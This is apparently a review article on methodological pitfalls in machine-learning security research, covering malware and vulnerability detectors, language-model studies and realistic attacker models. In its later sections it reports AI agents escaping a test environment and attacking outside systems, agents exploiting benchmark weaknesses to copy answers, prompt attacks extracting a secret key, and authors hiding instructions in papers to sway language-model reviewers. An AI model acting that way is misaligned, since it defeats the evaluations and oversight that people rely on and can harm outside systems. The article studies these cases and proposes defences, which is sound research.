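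Some pitfalls may be more common than the review suggests. Papers often did not explain how the researchers chose their settings or split their data, and many did not try to explain the model's decisions. In those cases, the reviewers marked the pitfall as unclear.

The team also contacted 135 authors whose papers it had reviewed, and 49 replied, representing 13 of the 30 papers. All agreed that their own paper might have at least one pitfall, and on average they named 2.77. Almost all, 92 per cent, said that lab-only evaluations were frequent in security research, and 77 per cent said the same of the base rate fallacy. They were less sure about remedies, and 44 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid. Authors who accepted the criticism may have been more willing to reply, so these answers do not show that the others agreed.

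### Which store did the app come from?

Arp and colleagues ran four experiments to measure how much the pitfalls can distort results. The first used AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80 per cent of its apps come from Google Play, but 70 per cent of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese stores. A sample from the whole collection therefore contains harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese stores.

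The researchers combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones, taken either from two Chinese stores or from Google Play. They trained linear SVMs on Drebin's features and on Opseqs, the features of another detector.

| Measure | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
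| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

With Drebin's features, the detector missed 3.6 per cent of the malware from Chinese stores but 15.4 per cent of the malware from Google Play. Accuracy barely changed, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the problem. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise the store.

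Greater difficulty in detecting Google Play malware is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a further test, where harmless and malicious apps all came from the same Chinese store, Drebin's recall was only 0.801 for one store and 0.762 for the other. Malware from the Chinese stores was therefore easy to detect only when the harmless apps came from somewhere else. The original Drebin collection has a similar bias.

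### Two simple methods that beat neural networks

VulDeePecker is a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Arp and colleagues tested it on 39,757 short pieces of code, 26 per cent of them labelled vulnerable. The vulnerabilities involved buffers, blocks of memory that can overflow when a program writes too much into them. At a false-positive rate of 2.9 per cent, VulDeePecker found 81.8 per cent of the vulnerable pieces. A linear SVM whose only input was which groups of three neighbouring symbols occurred in each piece found 96.3 per cent and was one-eighteenth the size.

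VulDeePecker is designed to use the order of symbols throughout the code, but the SVM did better without most of that information. Arp and colleagues conclude that the network relies on artefacts. Using an attribution method, they found that the network often gave high relevance to brackets and commas, which are common in both classes. They also found that some buffer sizes occurred almost only in harmless code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in harmless code.

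The buffer sizes are weak evidence against VulDeePecker itself, because it replaces all numbers with placeholders before the network receives the code. However, removing the sizes can make it impossible to tell whether a buffer overflows, so the label no longer follows from the input. The SVM's success shows that the network's complexity was unnecessary for this dataset, but not that every pattern the two models used was spurious.

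The other comparison concerned Kitsune, which detects network attacks with 13 neural networks and 115 features per data packet. Its test data contain 119 minutes of traffic from three computers and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai malware begins to spread. The researchers compared Kitsune with the boxplot rule, a standard way to find unusual values. It counted the packets in each ten-second window and raised an alarm if the number fell outside these limits:

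lower limit = Q₁ − 1.5·(Q₃ − Q₁)

upper limit = Q₃ + 1.5·(Q₃ − Q₁)

A quarter of the windows in normal traffic have fewer packets than Q₁, and a quarter have more than Q₃. If Q₁ were 400 and Q₃ were 600, the rule would raise an alarm for any window with fewer than 100 or more than 900 packets.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the boxplot rule detected 99.6 per cent of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2 per cent. The task was easy because the number of packets in the recording changed sharply when the attack began, after 74 minutes, and all harmless traffic seemed to stop. Arp and colleagues argue that this recording cannot justify a system as complex as Kitsune. They do not claim that the boxplot rule would detect Mirai in a real network, where the attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic.

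### Authors recognised by code they did not use

The remaining experiment measured how much two authorship attribution methods rely on the unused template code in Google Code Jam programs. When Arp and colleagues removed this code only from the test programs, the accuracy of both methods fell by 48 per cent.

That figure overstates how much the templates had inflated the original results, because the classifiers had learned to rely on code that was then removed. After retraining on programs without unused code, accuracy was only 6 and 7 per cent lower than at the start. Coding style was still enough to identify most contestants. A model can thus rely heavily on a spurious pattern even when a better one is available, and retraining without the spurious pattern may reduce accuracy only slightly.

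### How far the catalogue can be trusted

The team chose the 30 papers by hand to cover many topics and to show prominent use of machine learning, so the percentages are not estimates of how common the pitfalls are in security research as a whole. Even if the sample had been random, 18 affected papers out of 30 would be compatible with a true share between about 41 and 77 per cent.

Finding a pitfall in a study also does not prove its result wrong. In the experiments on authorship and Android malware, both approaches still had useful, though lower, accuracy. Arp and colleagues chose the four cases from areas in which they had published. They did not measure the effects of data snooping, biased parameters, the base rate fallacy or inappropriate threat models in these experiments, and they relied on earlier studies for the effect of wrong timing on malware detectors.

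Some pitfalls are unavoidable. For example, researchers may have no representative data or no ethical way to test an attack on real users. *Taking the Red Pill* (2023), a magazine article by the team, advises them to reduce the problems they can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers judge a result but does not make the measured performance more realistic.

Biggio supports the team's conclusions and stresses that security data age quickly because attackers adapt and the observed systems change. This makes it difficult or even impossible to collect large amounts of representative data. *Beyond the TESSERACT*, which Arp co-authored, poses a more serious challenge. It compares two collections of Android apps from 2014–2018 that, by its account, follow the published recommendations. Five detectors all scored higher on one collection than on the other.

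The collections differ in several ways that the recommendations do not settle. One includes only malware flagged by at least 15 scanners, while the other includes malware flagged by at least four and so probably has harder cases. They also date apps differently. Old malware often reappears years later, so a collection based on the date of an app's code can change depending on when researchers assemble it. The choice of training and test periods can also make results look good by chance.

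The comparison weakens the original advice less than it seems to, because the collection with the higher scores takes its harmless apps from Google Play and its malware from VirusShare, a separate archive. Arp and colleagues had warned against this kind of mixture.

### Has practice changed?

None of the later reviews compares similar papers from before and after 2022, so it is unclear whether the catalogue has improved research. Earlier advice had a limited effect. *TESSERACT* found that malware studies following existing guidelines on timing still had unrealistic timing and proportions of malware. In 2024, *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* reported that such biases persisted.

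McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) selected papers more systematically for *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, a newer review of research on systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, for instance to defend a network. They searched three databases, found 1,603 papers and used fixed criteria to narrow them down to 66 from 2018–2025. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls, most of them specific to this kind of learning. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, found at least one of its nine pitfalls in every paper. Methodological problems therefore remain common, but the lists of pitfalls differ too much to reveal a trend.

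*Beyond the TESSERACT* reports that 95 per cent of the Android malware datasets it surveyed violate at least three of its recommendations. Those recommendations were new in 2025, so the figure does not show that researchers had ignored the advice from 2022.

Biggio hopes for software that automates good practice. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt at detecting the pitfalls automatically, using a small language model and the labels from the 30-paper review. Accuracy was between 90 and 100 per cent for seven pitfalls, but for biased parameters the tool was almost no better than guessing. They could not test sampling bias or data snooping, the two most common pitfalls, because too few papers were free of them. At most 20 papers were left for testing, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well the tool would work on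 new papers.

Other researchers can find mistakes more easily if they can run the original code. Heye and colleagues cite a study of 744 papers on machine learning from the leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 came with code or other materials, and only 20 per cent of the code collections tested gave the published results. Reproducing a published result would not reveal most of the ten pitfalls, since a biased experiment can give the same biased result every time. But Arp and colleagues could run their four experiments only because they could obtain the data and reproduce the systems.

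## Do studies of language models and vulnerability detectors repeat these mistakes?

Studies of large language models repeat several mistakes from the 2022 catalogue, such as leaked test data and spurious correlations, and make some new ones. *Chasing Shadows* describes nine pitfalls in this research. Its 15 authors include three members of the 2022 team, Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and Christian Wressnegger, as well as researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 that depended on language models, and reviewed all 72 they found.

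### Nine pitfalls in five stages

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of general text (pre-training) and then on a smaller, specialised collection (fine-tuning). Users control it with written instructions, called prompts. The table shows where each pitfall arises and how many of the 72 papers it affected.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong | Fully present | Including partly or probably present |
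|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data poisoning | Researchers train on internet data without checking for tampering | 3 | 20 |
| Data collection | Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 8 | 15 |
| Pre-training | Data leakage | The model has already seen the test data | 15 | 47 |
| Fine-tuning | Model collapse | The model learns from text that language models wrote | 10 | at least 10 |
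| Fine-tuning | Spurious correlations | The model relies on patterns unrelated to the task | 4 | 22 |
| Prompting | Context truncation | The input exceeds the model's limit, so the model never receives part of it | 14 | 24 |
| Prompting | Prompt sensitivity | Every test uses the same prompt, although another wording might change the result | 13 | 23 |
| Evaluation | Surrogate fallacy | Researchers extend findings about one model to others they did not test | 14 | 34 |
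| Evaluation | Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact model version | 53 | 62 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, but the papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of the cases. 73.6 per cent of the papers did not give the exact model version, and none of these mentioned the omission as a problem. The standard was strict, because a paper counted if it left out a single detail, such as the number of bits used to store each parameter.

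The count for model ambiguity is more reliable than the count for data leakage. Two reviewers judged each paper independently, and their agreement was 0.69 for model ambiguity but only 0.28 for data leakage, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 27 of the 47 leakage cases, the reviewers had no explicit evidence but considered leakage likely, for instance because the test data had been public before the developers collected the model's training data.

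### How much the pitfalls matter

The team ran experiments to test the effects of several pitfalls. In one, they rebuilt a hate-speech detector whose developers had not said which version of GPT-4 they used. Its accuracy was 88.70 per cent with one version and 77.16 per cent with another, and the share of hateful posts it found fell from 82 to 41 per cent. However, the three versions tested were GPT-4, a preview of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, which are related but separate models rather than updates of one model.

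A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers told models to keep a secret key and tried to extract it with 1,000 attack prompts. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6 per cent of attempts and a later one in 16.1 per cent. For the open model CodeLlama 7b, two ready-made versions from different providers, both with 4 bits per parameter, revealed it in 15 and 58 per cent. A paper that names only "CodeLlama 7b" could report either result.

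To measure the effect of leakage, the team trained a small model to find vulnerabilities and added test data to its training data. Adding 20 per cent of the test data raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they added more.

*Chasing Shadows* then tested seven commercial and open models for real leakage. It gave each model the first half of 100 functions and 100 change descriptions from PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable code, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them. The paper calls this strong evidence against leakage, but a model may benefit from training text that it cannot reproduce.

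Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens, and by that criterion were affected by context truncation. In three common datasets, between 42 and 65 per cent of the vulnerable functions are longer than that, so a model with this limit may never receive the faulty line. The paper's text gives the average as 49 per cent, but its table gives 53 per cent. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this problem mainly concerns older ones.

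The last experiment trained a small model on Python code, had it write new code, trained the next model on that code, and repeated this for ten generations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the less a model expects a text. For N tokens with probabilities pᵢ, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ]

If a model gives every token a probability of ¼, for example, the perplexity is 4. The code became less predictable and more uneven with each generation when measured with the original model. This shows that the later models drifted away from the real code, but it doesn't measure how many of their programs failed. The experiment was also an extreme case, because each generation was trained only on the output of the one before.

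### Detectors that react to irrelevant changes

Papers on repairing and detecting vulnerabilities had the most pitfalls on average. Most learned vulnerability detectors receive a single function and decide whether it contains a security flaw. The 2022 team had already beaten one such detector, VulDeePecker, with a much simpler model.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) of the Max Planck Institute in Bochum examined six detectors based on language models. They changed the test programs in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding comments or code that never runs. On one dataset, average accuracy fell only from 65.7 to 63.2 per cent, but adding an extra function that does nothing lowered accuracy by between 1.8 and 18.1 percentage points, depending on the detector.

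Developers can add altered programs to the training data to make a detector more robust. This recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance when the training and test programs had the same kind of change. When the kinds differed, the detectors did worse than those trained without altered programs, because they had learned to ignore only the particular changes they were trained on rather than irrelevant code in general.

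A second test used 13,100 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each. The table shows average accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Training data | Tested on ordinary data | Tested on vulnerable and repaired pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Vulnerable and repaired pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

A detector that gave both versions of a function the same answer would score 50 per cent. The worst detector scored 29 per cent, so its answers did depend on the difference but were usually wrong. One possible reason is that repairs often add code, such as an extra check, and the detectors associated more code with more danger.

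### Labels that a single function cannot settle

Suppose a function divides a number by "num_splits". If that value is zero, the program crashes. Whether an attacker can cause this depends on the rest of the program, which may check the value before calling the function. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found this example in a standard dataset and investigated how common such cases are.

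Researchers reviewed 81 papers on learned vulnerability detection from 2020 to 2024. In 88 per cent of them, the detector had to judge individual functions. Two of the researchers then spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Only 151 were the source of a vulnerability, and confirming each one required information from outside the function. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, the researchers could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

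If it is impossible to tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable, the detectors' high scores must have another explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function.

| Dataset | Labels confirmed, out of 100 | Best published F1 score | F1 score from word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 47 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
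| DiverseVul | 65 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On the first two datasets, word counts came close to the best published results. Risse and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the detectors' success. This conclusion is too strong, because word counts failed on DiverseVul, the dataset with the most accurate labels. A function can also contain useful evidence without settling whether it is vulnerable. For example, an unchecked division is more likely to cause trouble than a checked one. The study does show that a high score on these datasets doesn't prove that a detector can find vulnerabilities.

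### Language models compared with counting

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, compared language models with some of the oldest tools in software engineering. A code metric is a number that describes a simple property of a program, such as how many loops it has. The researchers, from Konrad Rieck's group in Berlin, calculated 23 metrics from the syntax tree t of each function:

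μ(t) = R(M(F(t)))

To count loops, F selects all the loops, M replaces each with the number 1, and R adds up the results. Other choices of M and R give the depth of nested loops or the largest number of terms in an expression.

They trained an ordinary classifier on these 23 numbers and tested it on PrimeVul, which contains 224,533 functions, 2.7 per cent of them vulnerable. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

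| Method | Parameters | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, the best language model | 125 million | 20.7 |
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.3 |
| StarCoder 2, a larger language model | 7 billion | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o, not trained for the task | not public | 5.3 |
| Random guessing | – | 4.4 |

The number of local variables alone gave more than 90 per cent of the score of all 23 metrics combined. Adding the metrics to the language models hardly changed the models' scores, which suggests that the models already had the information in the metrics.

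The researchers also tested whether the models' answers depended on the metrics. They took earlier and later versions of each function and recorded how much the model's prediction changed (Δy). They then estimated this change from the changes in the metrics alone (Δs) and calculated

R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − average Δy)²

A value of 1 would mean the metrics explain every change in the prediction, and 0 would mean they explain none. The value was 0.42 for UniXcoder, and 0.38 and 0.25 for two other models of the same size. Weissberg and colleagues call this a causal effect, but a real software update changes many things at once, so something else may have influenced both the metrics and the prediction.

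For the two models with about 7 billion parameters, R² was close to zero. The researchers suspect that these models relied on other simple features, because a deeper analysis should have given better scores. Another possible explanation is the benchmark, since even a model that understands code well cannot score highly if a single function rarely contains enough information. The researchers say the metrics do well partly because the tests leave out context that would help more complex models.

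### What agents that find real flaws refute

All these experiments used language models that are now old. Risse and Böhme's detectors were small models from 2022 or earlier. The strongest general model in the Berlin comparison was GPT-4o, which was tested on isolated functions.

Current agents can search a whole program, run it and test whether suspected flaws are real. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that by October 2025 agents could discover, confirm and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Independent firms later checked 1,752 findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6 per cent. Some were in code that experts had examined for years.

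The survey used language models to rate much of its evidence, which is one of the nine pitfalls if nobody checks the ratings. Two of the researchers checked them, and at first agreed with the models on the level of autonomy in only 10 of 16 categories. After they clarified the rules, agreement on the highest level rose to 15 of 16.

These results show that language models can pick up more than superficial statistics of code. In 2025, Weissberg and colleagues saw little promise in simply using larger models and more data. The new agents use much stronger models but also work differently, so their success does not show which change mattered more.

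The agents succeed in a setting close to what the critics had asked for, with access to the whole program and a working demonstration of each flaw, so the results do not show that the old benchmarks were sound. Risse and colleagues had suggested such demonstrations as an alternative to yes-or-no labels. *DREA* (2026) takes a related approach, with a benchmark of 100 vulnerabilities and their repairs, each linked to the complete program. It also checks whether a model gives the right reason for its answer, although another language model does the checking.

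Nor is 90.6 per cent comparable with an F1 score of 20. It measures only precision (p), whereas the F1 score also depends on recall (r):

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Nobody knows how many flaws an agent misses in real software. An agent with a precision of 90.6 per cent would have an F1 score of 0.18 if it found a tenth of the flaws and 0.64 if it found half. Precision also varies greatly. According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5 per cent of the reports submitted to the software project curl in 2025 proved valid, compared with 97 per cent at another project, wolfSSL.

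Irrelevant code can still mislead strong agents. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, reduced the number of flaws that four current agents found by 52.0 to 60.7 per cent without changing how the programs behaved. They had searched for changes that mislead such agents, so ordinary code would probably cause far fewer errors. They also avoided leakage, one of the nine pitfalls, by using only vulnerabilities that became public after the models' release.

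### Benchmarks that an agent can break

An agent that is good at finding security flaws may find them in the test itself. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical benchmark, BrokenBench, which asks an agent to find flaws in programs that run in a sealed-off environment. The answers are stored outside that environment. The agent breaks out, copies them and gets full marks without solving a task.

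Rieck wrote this short article with three co-authors, and it grew out of a workshop in April 2026. It cites an audit in which agents exploited weaknesses in well-known benchmarks in every case. Some of the agents were told to cheat, so the audit shows what agents can do, not how often they cheat unprompted. But Lbath and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

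Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the programs in the test. They suggest hiding random strings, called canaries, in places an honest agent has no reason to visit. If an agent's output contains one, its score does not count. Before using a benchmark, developers could also pay for an agent to attack it. If the agent fails to break in on a budget of, say, $10,000, and the real tasks cost less than that to solve, high scores are more likely to reflect skill.

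Benchmarks also become outdated because developers repair the flaws and publish explanations of them, which then enter the training data of later models. The article recommends regularly replacing most of the tasks. A few should stay the same so that researchers can compare results over time.

Even an honest agent can get credit for a flaw it did not find. It may write a faulty test program and report the program's crash as a flaw in the software it was examining. A benchmark that only checks for a crash would accept this report. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators record the agent's actions from outside its environment. They also recommend running each task several times and reporting the worst result as well as the average, because the same agent may succeed once and fail the next time. The article does not test these proposals.

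The form of a question can also affect scores. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) cites a study in which switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers shifted safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. The paper examines whether published security scores for agents change similarly when a benchmark presents the same threat differently.

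## Do laboratory attacks match what real attackers can do?

Many studies test a model against an attacker who can compute its gradient and may change each input only slightly. Critics argue that few real attackers work this way, so a good result in such a test may be weak evidence about a system in use. Some of these critics also design attacks. Fabio Pierazzi, the first author of the paper on attacks in problem space, also co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The idea for the paper came from a 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Apruzzese and colleagues recall in their slides that participants from industry kept saying "Real attackers guess" there. Rieck and Biggio helped to write the seminar's report.

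### Security against whom?

A system can only be secure against a particular attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) therefore ask researchers to state what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which inputs the attacker may submit. They distinguish five kinds of limits on these inputs.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
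|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | No convincing example |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that delivers a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
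| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of the pirated match want the attack to succeed and will tolerate obvious cropping. In many cases a less visible change would help the attacker, but Gilmer and colleagues found no case where the attack depended on it. Yet more than fifty papers on defences used rules closest to the first row.

Descriptions of the attacker's knowledge are also imprecise. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending learning systems from the four leading security conferences of 2019–2021. The papers disagree on whether white-box knowledge includes the training data, so an attacker who knows everything else is "white-box" in one paper and "grey-box" in another. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping these terms and stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system. The 2022 catalogue of research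 mistakes similarly lists an inappropriate threat model as a pitfall.

### Small changes as a test

In the standard test for image classifiers, the attacker receives a random test image x with the correct label y and looks for the most damaging change δ within a fixed limit:

maximise over δ: loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A model's robustness score is the share of attacked images it still classifies correctly. The limit on the numerical distance between the original and altered images is meant to keep changes invisible, but this distance is a poor measure of what people see. In a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting everything by one pixel changes every brightness value from 0 to 255 or from 255 to 0, and hardly anyone would notice.

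A defence that scores well against one kind of attack may also fail against others. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for models that recognise handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. When they changed only the background and left the digits easy to read, the defended model failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, although it required no knowledge of the model. Half of these line attacks needed six queries or fewer.

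Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce the standard test as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 they seemed not to, because the best defences had only optimised the test score. But the fixed rules made it easy for researchers to check each other's work, and three follow-up studies found that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported. Researchers can also use the rules to spot faulty experiments. If a defence appears to withstand a white-box attacker better than a black-box one, the white-box attack must have been poor, because an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge.

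The standard test can therefore show that a defence is weak, but passing it does not show that a system is secure. Goodfellow adds that research on small changes may reveal basic facts about neural networks that later become useful for security.

### When does a hardened model pay off?

An attacker may not need to alter an input at all, because every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs. The attacker can submit unaltered inputs until one is misclassified, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Many defences increase the number of errors on ordinary inputs and so make this attack easier.

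Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much weight ordinary errors deserve. He argues that security also depends on whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. He suggests choosing a model based on how often it will face an attacker.

Suppose an undefended model misjudges 5 per cent of ordinary inputs and 95 per cent of attacked ones, while a hardened model misjudges 10 and 50 per cent. If attackers supply a share q of all inputs, the hardened model makes fewer mistakes when

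0.10·(1 − q) + 0.50·q < 0.05·(1 − q) + 0.95·q

This is true when q is greater than 10 per cent. In a real comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one hardened image classifier was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1 per cent of cases, and another was never the best choice.

This calculation treats all errors as equally costly and assumes that attackers keep using the attack from the test. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to estimate costs as well. An attack is likely if it brings the attacker a large benefit at low cost, and a defence is worth buying if it costs much less than the damage it prevents. Of the 88 papers they reviewed, 27 per cent did not mention costs.

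### What attackers do in practice

Attackers often have easier options than computing a subtle change to a classifier's input. Researchers studying self-driving cars have made stickers that cause a classifier to misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works in any light.

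The classifier is also only one part of a real system. Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe with a co-author from the company, has four layers:

1. The first looks for automated behaviour, which makes it hard to send the many quick queries that a black-box attack needs.
2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for unusual activity, such as an account that acts much faster than people normally do.
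4. Only the fourth examines the content, and this is where the neural networks that researchers usually attack are most useful.

A spammer whose post disappears does not learn which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time. The description gives no figures on how much spam gets through.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known companies' websites to steal passwords, to see what attackers do. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated 40 frequent targets. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 screenshots until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. All the tricks they identified were simple. For example, 25 pages showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had a cropped logo and 16 left out the name.

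The evidence shows that simple tricks are common, but it does not rule out advanced ones, which this search was unlikely to find. The search covered only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page that made the detector confidently wrong. A person looking at a screenshot could also miss a change designed to be invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the use of gradients in any given case, because only the attacker knows how the page was made. They also searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two entries for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but such a database contains only attacks that someone noticed and reported.

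The number of queries can be a misleading measure of an attacker's effort, as a 2021 competition showed. Four teams altered ten phishing pages so that all ten got past seven detectors. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. Third place went to one person who used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners spent some of their time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the difference in working time was probably smaller. Both entrants relied on knowledge of web pages rather than gradients.

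Few academic experiments resemble these cases. Of the 88 papers, 89 per cent considered only neural networks, 63 per cent used images, and 20 per cent tested a real system. The groups in Braunschweig, Berlin and Bochum have attacked a wider range of targets, but many of their attacks assume white-box access.

Apruzzese and colleagues do not want to abolish such tests. They think it is reasonable for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and equally reasonable for companies to deal with common threats first. They disagree with much of the field mainly about what a robustness score indicates about risk in practice.

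### Attacks without gradients

Some recent robustness research accepts much of the critique. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect intruders in computer networks, describes gradient attacks as powerful for research but not very practical in this field. It argues that outsiders cannot see or query the model, and cannot change one property of network traffic without affecting others. It considers changes that require no knowledge of the model more practical. This argument also supports the paper's proposal, which avoids resource-intensive defences.

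A model may be vulnerable even if real attackers cannot use gradients against it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could instead try random changes, keep the best one and repeat from there. The gradient mainly helps the attacker choose which changes to try. In *REPLICANT*, even randomly chosen pieces of harmless code disguised Android malware more than half the time.

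Another possibility is that one person computes the gradients and many others use the result. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, developed an attack that works like an ordinary image filter. For each pixel, the filter calculates a weighted sum of the pixel and its eight neighbours and adds it to the pixel:

x′ = x + x ∗ k

The filter k contains nine weights for each of the three colours, 27 numbers in all. Earlier attacks of this type used neural networks with millions of parameters. To find the weights, the researchers solve

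maximise over k: Σ loss(x + x ∗ k) − λ‖k‖²

for a set of training images, where λ limits how much the filter changes a picture. This step requires white-box access to a model. Afterwards, anyone can apply the filter to any picture in a single pass.

The researchers tested the attack on three older object-recognition networks. An attack counted as successful if the network's answer changed in any way. With only 100 training images, the filter succeeded against VGG-13 in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for a standard edge-detection filter. Larger filters and more training images raised the rates. The overall results are less clear because the paper gives success rates of 30 to 80 per cent for the small filters in one place and 45 to 94 per cent in another.

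Filters also worked on networks they were not made for, achieving 69 to 102 per cent of the success rate of a filter made for the target. An attacker could therefore prepare a filter on a public model and use it against a similar model without querying that model.

The changes were not subtle in these tests. Warnecke and Rieck used a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 25.5 brightness levels per pixel:

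255 / 10^(20/20) = 25.5

At 30 decibels the typical change is about eight levels, which is much harder to see, but filters carried over less reliably, with relative success rates as low as 50 per cent.

The attacker in these experiments also could not choose which wrong answer the model gave. Causing an error would be enough to get a banned picture past a content filter, but the same person could crop or blur the picture instead, as phishers do. The new filters work better than ordinary blurring only when both change the picture equally, which matters little to someone who can accept visible changes. The standard edge filter, which requires no access to any model, was about as effective as random noise. Applying the new filters takes little effort, but someone with access to a model must first create them.

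### Choosing one's own reviewers

Attacks on complete systems test the critique better because the attacker has to get past more than a classifier. Conferences often use software to match submissions with reviewers, partly by comparing them with what the reviewers have published. *No more Reviewer #2* (2023), which the Machine Learning and Security research group lists among its publications, used adversarial learning to mislead this software with altered PDF files.

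The attacker's access is realistic here, since authors control every word of their submission. They also have a strong interest in who reviews it. The main constraint is that the changes must not look odd to the people who read the paper afterwards. Whether the attack would get a paper accepted is less certain, because a hand-picked reviewer can still reject it and the organisers can change the assignment.

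An author working with a reviewer does not have that problem, but also has a simpler option. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, so the reviewer can bid high on the author's paper. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (2021) found a realistic assignment system very vulnerable to this. It proposes using bids only to train a model of each reviewer's preferences, so that a single dishonest bid has less influence.

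Attacks on the text are still worth preventing. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) studied how authors and reviewers could collude to manipulate how papers are matched to reviewers. After receiving the results, the platform that runs the matching added safeguards, which a major AI conference has used.

Authors have already attacked a newer kind of review software, language models used as reviewers. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), some scientists put invisible requests for a positive review into their papers after researchers had shown that these models follow hidden instructions. An academic attack can thus become a real one when it is easy and the reward is clear. The same paper reports that having a language model rewrite a submission once raised its score. This is even easier, since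 it requires no optimisation or hidden text. No conference policy forbids it, and a defence that only looks for hidden instructions would miss it.

### Falsifying a weather forecast

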